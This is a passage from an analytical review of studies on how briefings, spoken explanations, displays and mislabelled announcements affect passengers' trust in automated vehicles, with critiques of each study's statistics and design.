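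This evidence is unusually relevant because the experiment varied how good the system was, which most studies of trust don't do. But it had only 15 students across three groups, so even a large difference could easily fail to reach significance. The trust score also averaged ten ratings of different things, including trust in the display and confidence in one's own rating. A student who was quite certain that the system was dangerous would therefore have raised the score by reporting that certainty.

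The students may also have felt fairly comfortable because the car always accelerated at 50 mph, so they knew exactly when to brake, and nothing in a simulator could hurt them. Lee and See reported that constant faults damage trust less than erratic ones. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects passengers to judge a vehicle for themselves, since these students saw ten failures in ten days and most first-time robotaxi passengers will see none.

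### An introduction that led to crashes

In 2018, Körber, Baseler and Bengler tested how much an introduction affects what people do in a Level 3 car, where they can look away from the road for long periods. Forty participants took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive after receiving information that either promoted or lowered trust in the system. The drive included three traffic situations, and participants had another task to look at between them. Taking over was optional in two of the situations and necessary to avoid a collision in the other.

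Participants who had received the trust-promoting introduction looked less at the road and more at their other task. When they had to take over, they took 1.15 seconds longer on average and came closer to hitting the obstacle. Six of them hit it, while nobody from the trust-lowering group did. If the groups were equal in size, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

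Körber, Baseler and Bengler report that the odds of overruling the system in the optional situations were 3.65 to 5 times higher in the trust-promoting group. This may be a wording error, since one would expect people who trust a system more to overrule it less.

The crashes are stronger evidence of overtrust than any questionnaire, because the drivers behaved as if the system could handle a situation that it couldn't. But the experiment compared a flattering introduction with a discouraging one and had no group with a neutral one, so we can't tell whether the praise made people less careful or the caution made them more careful. The discouraging introduction also wasn't bound to look better. If nothing had gone wrong during the drive, it would only have made people watch the road unnecessarily.

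Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that how drivers reacted when ACC failed depended on their mental model of the system, while their trust in it had no effect. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can be right, because an introduction changes what people believe about a system as well as how they feel about it. Drivers may have crashed because they didn't know the car could miss an obstacle, and their high trust ratings may have reflected the same ignorance.

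Late take-overs are a problem only for drivers, so a robotaxi passenger who has read a glowing description and stares at a phone does not make a crash more likely. But the short introduction also changed where people looked, and therefore how much of the vehicle's driving they saw, and that effect may carry over to passengers.

### A malfunction on the first drive

Johannes Kraus and co-workers at Ulm University came closer to the passenger's situation in two simulator experiments published in 2019. They tested their feedback loop's prediction that trust falls less after a failure people expected. Both experiments used a Level 3 car that could overtake on a motorway by itself. When it malfunctioned, it gave a signal, slowed down and stopped on the hard shoulder without needing the driver to intervene, much as a robotaxi might.

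The first experiment had 31 participants with an average age of 24. While the car drove, they played Tetris for a prize, knowing that an accident or traffic violation would reset their score to zero. The simulation paused after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres so they could rate their trust on a 7-point scale. Fifteen participants had no malfunction, and their trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre. The other 16 had a malfunction halfway through. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre.

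By the seventh manoeuvre, people whose car had failed rated their trust in it at 5.99, slightly but not significantly higher than people whose car had never failed. Trust had in one sense recovered, as Kraus and co-workers say, but participants had just seen that the car could fail, and within a few minutes this no longer measurably affected their trust. They may have forgotten the failure, or they may have responded reasonably to a car that had dealt with it safely.

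Take-over requests also affected trust, which dipped after the first request and then recovered. It dropped again after another request near the end of the drive and was still falling when the measurements stopped. Robotaxi passengers don't receive take-over requests, so this result applies only to people who may have to drive.

The second experiment had 47 participants, who stayed in automated mode throughout and received no take-over requests. But they were not quite passengers, because they had to look at the road and touch the wheel when a beep sounded every minute. About half were told beforehand that reflections or glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and heard in detail how the car would then stop. This group also experienced a malfunction in the practice drive. The rest learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.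 About half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the main drive.

| Group | People | Trust before | Straight after | After the next manoeuvre | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no explanation | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Malfunction, explained beforehand | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| No malfunction, no explanation | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
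| No malfunction, explained beforehand | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

Trust fell by 0.47 without the advance explanation of malfunctions and by 0.08 with it. Kraus and co-workers concluded that telling people about malfunctions in advance can prevent the loss of trust. By the end of the drive, though, trust was almost the same in both groups.

The conclusion is also less secure than it looks, because Kraus and co-workers tested each group's curve separately. They found a significant dip and recovery in the group without an explanation (p = 0.039) but not in the group with one (p = 0.199), and they did not test whether the two dips differed. A result can be significant in one small group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ.

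The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. A dip and recovery can be measured as trust before, minus twice the trust straight after, plus the trust one manoeuvre later. This gives 5.60 − 2 × 5.13 + 5.55 = 0.89 without the explanation and 5.75 − 2 × 5.67 + 5.83 = 0.24 with it. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.37 and 0.18. The difference between the dips is 0.65, with a standard error of about 0.41 (p ≈ 0.14). If the explanation had no effect, about one such experiment in seven would still show a difference at least this large. The dip was smaller with the explanation, as the theory predicts, but 23 people are too few to establish that the explanation reduced it.

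Trust also fell at the same point, by 0.12, among people who had the explanation but no malfunction, which slightly supports the theory. Kraus and co-workers suspect that the longer questionnaire at that point made people more critical. If so, the malfunction may not have lowered the well-informed group's trust at all.

#### Telling people or letting them practise

People who received the explanation had also practised the malfunction, so we can't tell from the second experiment which of the two helped. Everyone in the first experiment had gone through a malfunction during practice, but nobody had told them why it happened. Their trust still fell by 0.63 when the real malfunction came, more than in the second experiment's group with neither practice nor explanation. Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to protect trust, which makes it more likely that the explanation mattered. The published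 discussion doesn't draw this inference, and it is only suggestive because the two experiments used different people and different games.

Neither experiment tested the explanation without the practice. That case matters most for robotaxis, because a company can easily put a notice in its app but is unlikely to stage a breakdown for every new customer.

#### Whether the warning put people off

Kraus and co-workers found no significant sign that explaining malfunctions before the main drive lowers trust, as companies might fear. Trust at that point averaged 5.33 without the explanation and 5.19 with it. But the explanation may still have had an effect. With groups of 24 and 23 and the reported spread, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.7 of a point to a gain of about 0.45. The data are therefore compatible with the explanation lowering trust more than the malfunction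 itself did.

The timing of these ratings also matters, because participants gave them after the practice drive, when those with the explanation had already watched the car stop safely. Someone who reads a warning while deciding whether to book a robotaxi has had no such reassurance. In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, extra warnings did lower trust at the start, though those warnings were false. It seems safest to assume that a warning can reduce initial trust somewhat, and to ask whether that reduction is worth accepting.

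#### Steadier trust and better-founded trust

The table also shows how much trust differed between participants whose car malfunctioned and those whose car didn't. Without the explanation, the gap between the two groups grew from 0.38 before the malfunction to 0.96 straight after it. With the explanation, there was practically no gap at either point. On these numbers, people who knew less about malfunctions responded more to what the car did.

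This doesn't necessarily mean that their trust was better founded. People who knew that glare could make the car stop may have already allowed for it, and so learned little when it happened. A check by Kraus and co-workers supports this reading. Among people who had a malfunction, those given the explanation said they had expected it more (3.82 against 2.39). But the explanation may instead have given them a harmless-sounding reason for anything that went wrong. A car that kept stopping for white trucks would deserve less trust each time, and someone who dismissed every stop would trust it too much. With only one malfunction per person, the experiment couldn't distinguish between these possibilities.

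The study by Kraus and co-workers also couldn't show what happens when people feel at risk because, as they acknowledge, its malfunctions were mild and a simulator carries little danger. Hartwich and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *The first impression counts* (2019), which used both a driving simulator and a test track to follow how trust in highly automated driving develops. A test track adds the motion of a real car, but not the unpredictability of public traffic.

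Thirty people who were new to Level 3 driving trusted Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot more after using it on a German motorway than before. Trust also rose in the simulator when nothing went wrong, so the simulator result is probably not just a product of the laboratory. The motorway study does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

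## Simulator experiments on what the vehicle says and when

A briefing sets a passenger's expectations before the ride, and the interface can add information at every junction. Researchers have used simulators to compare messages that differ in content, timing, amount and form, while keeping the road, traffic and driving the same. The simulated vehicle usually makes no mistakes.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

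Much of this research goes back to an experiment with 64 students at Stanford University. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (*Why did my car just do that?*, 2014) had them drive 12 km in a simulator built from part of a Ford Mustang. The students steered and chose their speed, but the car braked by itself for sudden hazards such as debris or a pedestrian in the road. About a second before it braked, a quarter of the students heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), a quarter heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a quarter heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a quarter heard no message.

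Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, accepted the car more. All the students rated how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car, and those who heard a reason gave it an average score of 24.3, against 21.4 for everyone else. The score seems to be the sum of four ratings out of ten, so the gain was about three-quarters of a point per word. None of the words measures trust directly, and rating a car as dominant does not obviously mean trusting it, though later papers often cite the result as a gain in trust.

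The result helps answer whether any calm voice would reassure people. The what and why messages had the same voice and timing and were about equally long, but Koo and colleagues report a gain only for messages that gave a reason. If the voice alone had produced the gain, "Car is braking" should have raised acceptance too. The comparison isn't a perfect control, because a message that states the obvious may annoy people and cancel out any benefit of the voice.

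Students who heard the full message felt worst, and those who heard only the reason felt best. However, the figures reported for this result are inconsistent. The test statistic, F(1, 60) = 5.90, gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the paper prints "p < 0.001". Koo and colleagues also write that they reversed the scale so that higher scores meant better feelings, yet the group they describe as feeling worst has the higher score (15.57 against 11.75). They probably never reversed the scores, in which case their conclusion stands, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

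Students who heard the full message drove best, going off the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only "Car is braking". Koo and colleagues suggest that this shorter message made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job. This is plausible, but the researchers looked at six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found an effect on only one. Its p-value works out at about 0.011. If the messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one measure would still have a p-value this low about 6 percent of the time.

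Koo and colleagues recommend telling drivers both the action and the reason in dangerous situations, and only the reason at other times. The main advantage of the longer message is that it helps drivers keep their lane, which a robotaxi passenger doesn't have to do. The longer message may also not give passengers the bad feelings it gave drivers, since Koo and colleagues attribute those to having to take in two things at once while driving.

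How an explanation affects trust may also depend on how risky the situation seems. *Information vs situation* (2025), from Uppsala University, describes a 2020 experiment by Ha and colleagues that compared no explanation, a simple one and an "attributional" one, which names a cause for the vehicle's behaviour. Participants judged four situations with different levels of risk. Where the risk seemed low, they trusted the vehicle most with the attributional explanation and least with none. Where it seemed high, the order was reversed.

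So an explanation that reassures a passenger in slow traffic may unsettle one during an emergency stop, possibly because it confirms that the danger was real. A passenger who learns that someone nearly stepped in front of the car might trust it less because it stopped so late, or more because it stopped at all. Which reaction is justified depends on how well the car handled the danger, which a trust rating alone doesn't measure.

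### Seven seconds before or one second after

The 32 participants in Du and colleagues' simulator experiment were closer to passengers because, although they sat in the driver's seat, the car drove itself and they could not take over. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. On one drive the car explained nothing. On another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third it explained within a second after acting, and on the fourth it asked for permission before acting.

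Participants trusted the car more when it explained beforehand than when it said nothing (p = 0.013) or explained afterwards (p = 0.018). Du and colleagues also compared the average rating from the two drives with explanations with the rating from the silent drive, and found no significant difference (p = 0.482). This result counts against their prediction, drawn from uncertainty reduction theory, that an explanation raises trust whenever it is given. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the average combines a drive on which they helped with one on which they apparently didn't.

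The early and late messages both named an action and its cause, but only the early ones gave people time to expect the action. If the reason were what mattered, the late messages should have helped too, so this looks like evidence that people value the forewarning. It supports intention displays more than explanations in the strict sense.

The comparison has a flaw, though, because the events differed between the drives. On the drive with early explanations, people met an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam and a police car with its siren on. On the drive with late explanations, a truck stopped abruptly in front of them, and on the silent drive a vehicle ahead swerved. Some of the difference in trust could therefore come from some events being calmer than others. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but the problem remains because each kind of message was always paired with the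 same set of events.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 100 metres in seven seconds. It can announce a new route or a slow vehicle that far ahead, but not a stop for someone who has just stepped out between two vans. The events most likely to frighten a first-time passenger often leave time only for a late explanation or a very short early one. Koo and colleagues' one-second warnings are closer to that case, but neither experiment varied the length of the warning.

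#### Asking permission

In Du and colleagues' experiment, people rated the car that let them refuse its plans as less trustworthy (p = 0.04) and less intelligent than the car that only announced what it would do. The researchers had expected people to trust the car most when they could refuse. One of that car's questions was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", so people learned of a difficulty that they never heard about on the other drives. Trusting the car less may have been a reasonable response to that information.

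When participants ranked the four drives by trust at the end, however, asking permission this time did about as well as explaining beforehand. Both ranked above silence and late explanations. Du and colleagues suggest that people's own idea of trust may differ from the one in the questionnaire, which included competence and predictability. The wording of the ranking question may also explain the difference. It asked how much people trusted the vehicle based on how it gave them information, so they may have ranked the style of communication. A robotaxi company could use this experiment to support either design, depending on which measure of trust it chose.

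#### Explanations after the event

Du and colleagues compare their result with a 2018 experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, in which a car explained its take-over requests after making them. The explanations did not significantly increase trust, but participants felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the requests. Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation raises trust only if it comes before the action.

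Timing may not be the only reason these explanations failed to increase trust. A car issues a take-over request when it can't continue alone, so explaining the request means explaining a limit. Someone who understands that limit better has no particular reason to trust the car more. The explanations may still have given passengers or drivers what they need from an explanation, but the experiment measured how well people felt they understood, not whether they could correctly predict the next request.

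Explanations also had no measurable effect on anxiety in Du and colleagues' experiment. A 2016 experiment by Koo and colleagues had found that warnings before automatic braking made drivers less anxious. Du and colleagues think the results differed because the drivers in the 2016 experiment were controlling the car when it suddenly braked. Participants in the later experiment also had little anxiety to reduce, averaging 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

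### When to stay silent

A useful message can be unwelcome if it interrupts a film. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated car, seen through a virtual-reality headset. The headset also showed their own hands and phone, so they could use the phone during the ride. Most participants had never been in an automated vehicle.

Each participant tried two versions of a voice assistant. One described every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to rules the researchers had fixed in advance. When both versions spoke, they used the same recording. Participants then rated each event on 7-point scales. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the assistant that always spoke, and the second for the selective one.

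| Event and passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Interruption | Usefulness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing; watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 | 5.29 / 4.63 |
| Roadworks; watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 | 5.05 / 4.71 |
| Emergency vehicle; phone task with pauses | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 | 5.88 / 5.56 |
| Later arrival time; phone task with pauses | Waited | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 | 4.44 / 4.88 |
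| Blocked drop-off point; watching a video | Waited | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 | 4.73 / 5.00 |
| Slight slowdown; watching a video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 | 4.29 / 4.98 |

People felt less interrupted when the vehicle delayed its messages, and the delayed messages were not significantly less useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but people missed having the information, even when they had been watching the road and could see the pedestrian themselves.

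Trust averaged 4.95 with the assistant that always spoke and 4.96 with the selective one, but the difference between them varied with the event. Trust tended to be lower when the assistant stayed silent about the pedestrian and higher when it stayed silent about the slowdown. The overall pattern was significant, but none of the six individual differences was. Participants rated their trust in the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent, so a high score need not mean that they trusted the driving.

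Both assistants gave the same message about the emergency vehicle at the same moment, which makes it a useful check on the ratings. People still found the message slightly more interrupting from the selective assistant. A voice may stand out more on a quieter ride, or the difference may be chance. Either way, ratings on these scales can differ by half a point even when the message is the same.

In their answers to the open questions, participants explained why they wanted to hear about a pedestrian they could already see. One said that a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Another felt that silence took away evidence that the car had detected the event. A passenger can't tell from silence whether the car has missed an event or decided it is too obvious to mention. Hamid and colleagues therefore suggest a brief acknowledgement, with any details left for later.

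The acknowledgement would help passengers judge the car only if it depended on what the sensors had detected. In the experiment, it was a recording tied to a scripted event. If a real robotaxi played a soothing tone at every zebra crossing, passengers could not tell from the tone whether the car had detected anyone.

### How much to show, and to whom

Individual responses in Hamid and colleagues' experiment also varied widely around the average. Participants who reported little trust in automated vehicles in general before the rides tended to trust the communication more when the assistant always spoke, while those who reported more trust tended to prefer the selective assistant. Initial trust had a correlation of 0.72 with the difference in people's trust between the two assistants, so it statistically accounts for about half of the variation in that difference.

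A 2021 simulator experiment had found a weaker pattern of this kind with screens. Its 50 participants, none of whom had experienced highly automated driving, sat in the passenger seat for three identical 7 km rides. On one ride, the centre screen showed only a speedometer. On another, it constantly showed the road users, traffic lights and signs the car had detected, with a countdown to the next manoeuvre. On the third, it showed these details only for nine complicated situations, starting ten seconds before each. They were visible for 26 percent of the ride, and the rest of the time the screen showed the speed, the remaining distance and confirmation that the system was on.

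Both detailed displays raised trust compared with the speedometer, with no significant difference between them. People also found the car much easier to understand and predict with them. Showing the details for a quarter of the ride seems to have worked about as well as showing them throughout, so the screen might be free for other uses the rest of the time.

The researchers divided participants by their initial trust. People with less trust tended to feel safest and most comfortable with the constant display, while people with more trust tended to feel that way with the occasional one. However, the two displays did not affect the groups' trust differently, and both groups found the occasional display more attractive. The "lower trust" group included everyone up to about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it was not limited to people with little trust. People who are very afraid of automated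 vehicles probably did not volunteer.

Together, the two experiments provide reasonable support for letting passengers choose how much they see and hear. But a passenger who already trusts the car too much is likely to pick the quiet setting, and so get the least information that could correct that overtrust. The vehicle should probably give a few messages, such as those about seat belts or one of its known limits, whatever setting the passenger chooses.

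People in the Uppsala research also disagreed about how much information the car should give. In a workshop, some participants designed a minimal screen like an ordinary satnav's, because they wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency. Others designed a screen that showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next. The researchers then used these two designs in an online study with 206 people, who imagined themselves at the wheel.

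In one scenario, which resembled the stop on the empty street, the car slowed to 20 km/h on a suburban road with no visible obstacle, and then a school came into view from behind some trees. In the other, a car cut in on a motorway. *Information vs situation* reports that the amount of information significantly affected trust and comfort. The share of the driving that people would hand over also depended on the road and on what happened there. A passenger's rating of the display may therefore not predict whether they would let the car drive.

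Experiments differ on whether the amount of information matters. The Uppsala study cites a 2020 simulator experiment by Mackay and colleagues, in which people found the system trustworthy and safe whichever type of feedback they received. It also cites a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by Morra and colleagues, in which a complete picture of the surroundings took more mental effort but made the ride less stressful. People who saw the fuller picture were also more willing to try a real automated vehicle.

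### Showing perception, predictions and plans

"More information" can mean different things, and Mark Colley and co-workers tested some of them separately in a series of experiments with pictures laid over the view through the windscreen. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these experiments.

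In a 2021 study, colouring the objects in view to show how the car had classified them made people more aware of the situation but did not change their trust or mental workload. In 2022, the same researchers compared displays of what the car had detected, what it predicted and what it planned. Showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users made the display more demanding.

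The planned path shows what the car intends to do, so this result agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that forewarning matters. It is also the easiest of these displays to check. A passenger sees within seconds whether the car follows the line on the windscreen, but few passengers could say whether the car should have coloured a distant shape as a cyclist. Following the line, like any correct announcement, shows that the car is predictable but not that its plan was good.

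The form of the display matters too. In another of Colley's 2021 experiments, a symbol with a few words was enough to convey a critical situation, such as animals crossing. In the same year, Schneider and colleagues found that people had a better experience when lights or windscreen graphics explained where the car was going, but that further explanations in a smartphone app did not improve it further. An app may still be a good place for information before the ride, when passengers can't yet see the windscreen.

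#### A display that learns what people trust

Colour, size and transparency can be combined in too many ways to test by hand. In 2025, Jansen, Colley and colleagues introduced a method in which a program searches for displays that score well on trust, perceived safety and several other ratings while keeping mental workload low. The participant watches a 33-second ride with a display the program has chosen, then rates it. From the ratings, the program estimates which of 16 settings to change next, such as whether to show the planned path and how bold to make it.

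Colley and colleagues tested displays of this kind over three days with 74 Americans, who took part at home on their computers. Some started with a display designed by the program, others with one they had designed themselves or one based on the choices of eight experts, and a comparison group saw no display. After the first day, the researchers randomly assigned those with a display either to keep it unchanged or to have the program revise it once a day.

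In the group whose program continued, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.5 and then 4.7 on a 5-point scale. Over the three days, this group trusted the car more than the group with unchanged displays, but that comparison includes the first day, before the program had treated the two groups differently. The difference in how their trust developed was suggestive but not significant (p ≈ 0.08). The groups did diverge significantly in perceived safety and mental workload.

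People whose program had started from random settings also trusted the car more than people who used the experts' display. However, they had taken fifteen trial rides of 33 seconds each, just over eight minutes in total, before their three-minute ride. The group with the experts' display had only the three-minute ride that day. Some of the extra trust may have come from watching the car drive without incident for nearly four times as long.

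A more basic problem is that the program kept whatever made people report more trust, without any information about how well the car drove. It would search for the most reassuring display in the same way if the car handled only 90 of 100 difficult situations. This kind of optimization could serve calibrated trust if the program used a different score, such as how well passengers distinguish the car's good decisions from its bad ones. Colley and colleagues did not test such a score, and doing so would require passengers to see some bad decisions.

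### Sound for passengers who cannot see the road

Blind passengers, for whom driverless cars could make the greatest difference, cannot see a planned path shown on the windscreen. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested three amounts of sound in online videos. Of their 35 participants, 12 had visual impairments, ranging from moderate loss of sight to blindness. The responses seem to date from about 2021, because one question asks whether automated driving will become a reality in ten years, "by 2031".

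The basic version had only short sounds, such as one for setting off and another for stopping. The middle version added information about turns, the route and delays, much of it in speech. The fullest version also described two statues on the way and the car's surroundings at the destination, including a parked truck, and identified the safe side to get out.

Trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the basic version, 3.97 with the middle one and 3.94 with the fullest. Colley and colleagues conclude that people had enough information at the middle level. However, the middle version added speech as well as information to the basic one, so the extra trust could have come from either.

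A single average can hide how differently participants judged the fullest version. Visually impaired participants found it less practical than the middle version, and one of them wanted to switch off the sightseeing. But another, who was blind, particularly valued the description of the destination and asked for much more information, such as the current speed and the share of the journey completed. The fullest version combined entertainment, such as pointing out statues, with guidance on getting out of the car, which could keep someone from stepping into traffic. Passengers should be able to turn off the sightseeing and still get the exit guidance.

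Sounds can also create new worries. A sighted participant said that if the car usually signals pedestrians, a late or missing sound makes people wonder whether it has failed to detect one. Hamid and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with silence. Once a car has announced a few pedestrians, passengers use later announcements, or their absence, to judge whether it has detected others.

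Du and colleagues describe a 2017 simulator experiment by Forster, Naujoks and Neukum, in which a car that announced its actions aloud scored higher on trust and usability than one that didn't explain them. The talking car also seemed more human, so the voice itself may account for some of the extra trust.

### What a simulator leaves out

The main advantage of a simulator is that it can repeat a ride exactly. When the 50 passengers in the 2021 experiment took the same 7 km ride three times, only the screen changed, so the screen is the best explanation for the differences in trust. On a public road, the second ride might have had heavier traffic or a nervous cyclist. Du and colleagues lost part of this advantage by using different events for different messages.

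Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, and most simulators do not reproduce the forces of a real stop. Koo and colleagues played a braking sound because their car did not move. Someone who reads "Person near the road" while sitting still has not been thrown against a seat belt. We can't tell from simulator results whether a warning would be more or less useful in a real car. It could be more useful because it gives the passenger time to brace, or less useful because a jolt may frighten people whatever the screen shows.

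The lack of danger also makes high trust hard to interpret. Under Lee and See's definition, a person must have something to lose, and participants in these studies had very little to lose. People watching a video at home can agree that they would rely on the car, but they are not relying on it while they watch.

Nearly all the results are participants' answers to questions, and the questions differed between studies. Koo and colleagues asked about adjectives, Du and colleagues about competence and predictability, and Hamid and colleagues about the decision to speak. Within about an hour, the same people gave Du and colleagues different answers about the vehicle asking permission. Comparing these scores as though they measured the same thing would be a mistake.

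In the 2021 experiment, passengers pressed a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable during the ride. They pressed it mostly at junctions and around other road users, and less when the screen gave them information. Their initial trust made no difference to how they used the lever, but it did affect how comfortable they later said the ride had been. The lever may have been too crude to pick up the difference, or people's earlier opinions may have influenced how they remembered the ride.

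Hamid and colleagues found that passengers' pupils widened more when the assistant stayed silent about the pedestrian and the roadworks than when it spoke about them. They take this to mean that passengers still responded to events without narration. Pupils also widen with effort and surprise, so the passengers may instead have been working harder to understand what the car was doing. Pupil size does not show whether a passenger trusted the car to the right extent.

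The participants were also mostly young. Koo and colleagues' students were 18 to 27, Hamid and colleagues' participants were 19 to 30, and nobody in the 2021 experiment was over 38. Older people may hear speech less well, read a screen more slowly or start with different expectations. They are also among those who could benefit most from driverless cars.

The largest gap in these three experiments is that they tested the messages only in cars that drove well. Koo and colleagues' car braked for real hazards, Du and colleagues' car took reasonable actions throughout, and the car in the 2021 experiment replayed a drive without errors. Because none of them tested the same messages in a car that drove worse, they can't show whether the messages made trust better calibrated.

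## Experiments with mistaken vehicles and mistaken explanations

Tests in a car that never makes mistakes can't show whether an explanation informs passengers or merely soothes them, so researchers need to introduce errors in the driving or the explanation on some rides but not others. They can vary how well the car drives to see whether passengers' trust changes with its ability. It is easier to vary whether the explanation is true, which only takes a different recording, and see whether passengers notice false statements and what they then conclude about the car.

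The robotaxi on the empty street could go wrong in three ways that should affect trust differently.

| What goes wrong | Example | What should happen to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The car errs and reports the error | It brakes for a plastic bag, then announces "Braked for a harmless object" | Trust in the driving should fall a little, but trust in the announcements may rise |
| The car errs and the explanation hides the error | It brakes for a plastic bag and announces "Obstacle ahead" | Trust in both should fall, but the passenger has no reason to lower either |
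| The car drives well but explains wrongly | It brakes for a pedestrian and announces "Cyclist ahead" | Trust in the announcements should fall, and trust in the driving should fall if the same mistake could affect it |

### A van labelled as a bus

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers are better off not hearing about a car's small mistakes. Their example is a car that mistakes a van for a bus. Suppose it stops behind the van, which has stopped in its lane. A passenger who hears "Stopping because bus stopped on my lane" may look up, see a van and wonder what else the car has got wrong. The explanation "Stopping because vehicle stopped on my lane" would not reveal the same mistake, because it is true of both vans and buses. The paradox in the title is that developers and remote operators would want to know about the mistake, but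 hearing about it may only worry a passenger.

The van and the bus appear only in the paper's introduction. In the experiment, the automated car mistook another car for a van, a pedestrian for a cyclist and a green traffic light for one that was switched off. The 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and took three rides through a simulated city, each lasting 4 to 5.5 minutes. They could not take control of the car, which obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions on every ride.

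Omeiza and colleagues used a program to draft the spoken sentences, then edited the wording and timing. The program relied on a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as whether the light ahead is red, trained on driving data to predict the car's next action. When the prediction matched what the simulated car did, the program traced the branches that had led to it, scored how much each fact had mattered, and put the important facts into a fixed sentence pattern. The pattern gave the car's action and the other road user's type, behaviour and location. When the prediction was wrong, the program instead used fixed rules and the simulator's record of what was on the road.

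For one ride, they made all the sentences vague. Traffic lights became "traffic sign", pedestrians became "road users", and everything else that moved became "vehicle". These words alone would not hide every mistake. A pedestrian the car mistook for a cyclist would be called a "vehicle", so the editing had to cover such cases.

The other two rides had announcements in specific sentences. For one ride, the researchers chose a realistic error rate of about 5 percent, based on how often existing software misidentifies traffic and traffic lights, and made one of the 22 announcements wrong. For the other, they made 12 of 24 wrong. Participants pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe during a ride, and rated each ride on 7-point scales.

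| Average response | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per minute | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Omeiza and colleagues expected vague explanations to make people feel safer, but people felt no safer with them than with specific explanations that were nearly all correct. In a 2024 preprint, they wrote that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety. They rightly dropped that claim from the published version, since the two averages are almost identical.

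People were significantly more anxious on the ride with 12 errors than on either of the others. They also felt less safe on it than on the ride with one error. The wish to take control differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with 12 errors. From this, Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers may tolerate disclosed errors better than researchers had assumed. The averages don't support this very well, because the wish to take control rose by about half a point from the vague ride to the ride with one error, and by about the same amount again to the ride with 12. With 39 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

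As in Du and colleagues' experiment, each kind of explanation always came with its own route, so some of the differences may come from the streets. After the ride with 12 errors, five people complained of aggressive driving, compared with one after the ride with vague explanations. That route may have had sharper corners, or the false explanations may have made ordinary driving feel worse.

### Whether the unease was a mistake

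The car drove equally well on all three rides, so people who felt less safe on the one with 12 errors were in no more danger. But they had good evidence that the car often misidentified what was in front of it, and they didn't know that the researchers had kept these errors from affecting its driving.

A short calculation shows how strong the evidence was. If a passenger starts out thinking the car is equally likely to mislabel 5 percent or 50 percent of what it describes, hearing one wrong label makes the bad software ten times as likely as the good (0.50 ÷ 0.05). Hearing one wrong label and 21 correct ones favours the good software by about 70,000 to 1. A few minutes of specific sentences would therefore be enough for a passenger who checked them against the road to tell which software the car had. Vague sentences would leave the odds unchanged. The driving gives much weaker evidence. In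 the earlier made-up example, a ride with no failures favours the car that handles 99 percent of difficult situations over the one that handles 90 percent by only about 1.6 to 1.

Some wrong labels should worry a passenger more than others. The car has to stop behind a stationary van or bus, so confusing the two matters little. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist could matter more, because they move differently and the car has to predict where they will go. The most worrying explanation is "Moving because traffic light is switched off on my lane", because it suggests that the car will drive through a junction whose signals have failed. One participant wanted more control at the lights after hearing such mistakes, which seems sensible.

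So the unease was a fair judgement of the car's perception, though unpleasant for someone who could do nothing about it. Vague sentences can hide errors, but they brought no benefit when the car's software was good, so only a company with bad software has much reason to use them. One participant felt less anxious with general words because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", although the car had no such understanding and made fewer mistakes only because general words are harder to get wrong.

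A vague description such as "large vehicle" is accurate, however, if the software can't distinguish whether a van or a bus is ahead. It becomes misleading when the software has identified a bus and the company has it announce "vehicle" in case the identification is wrong.

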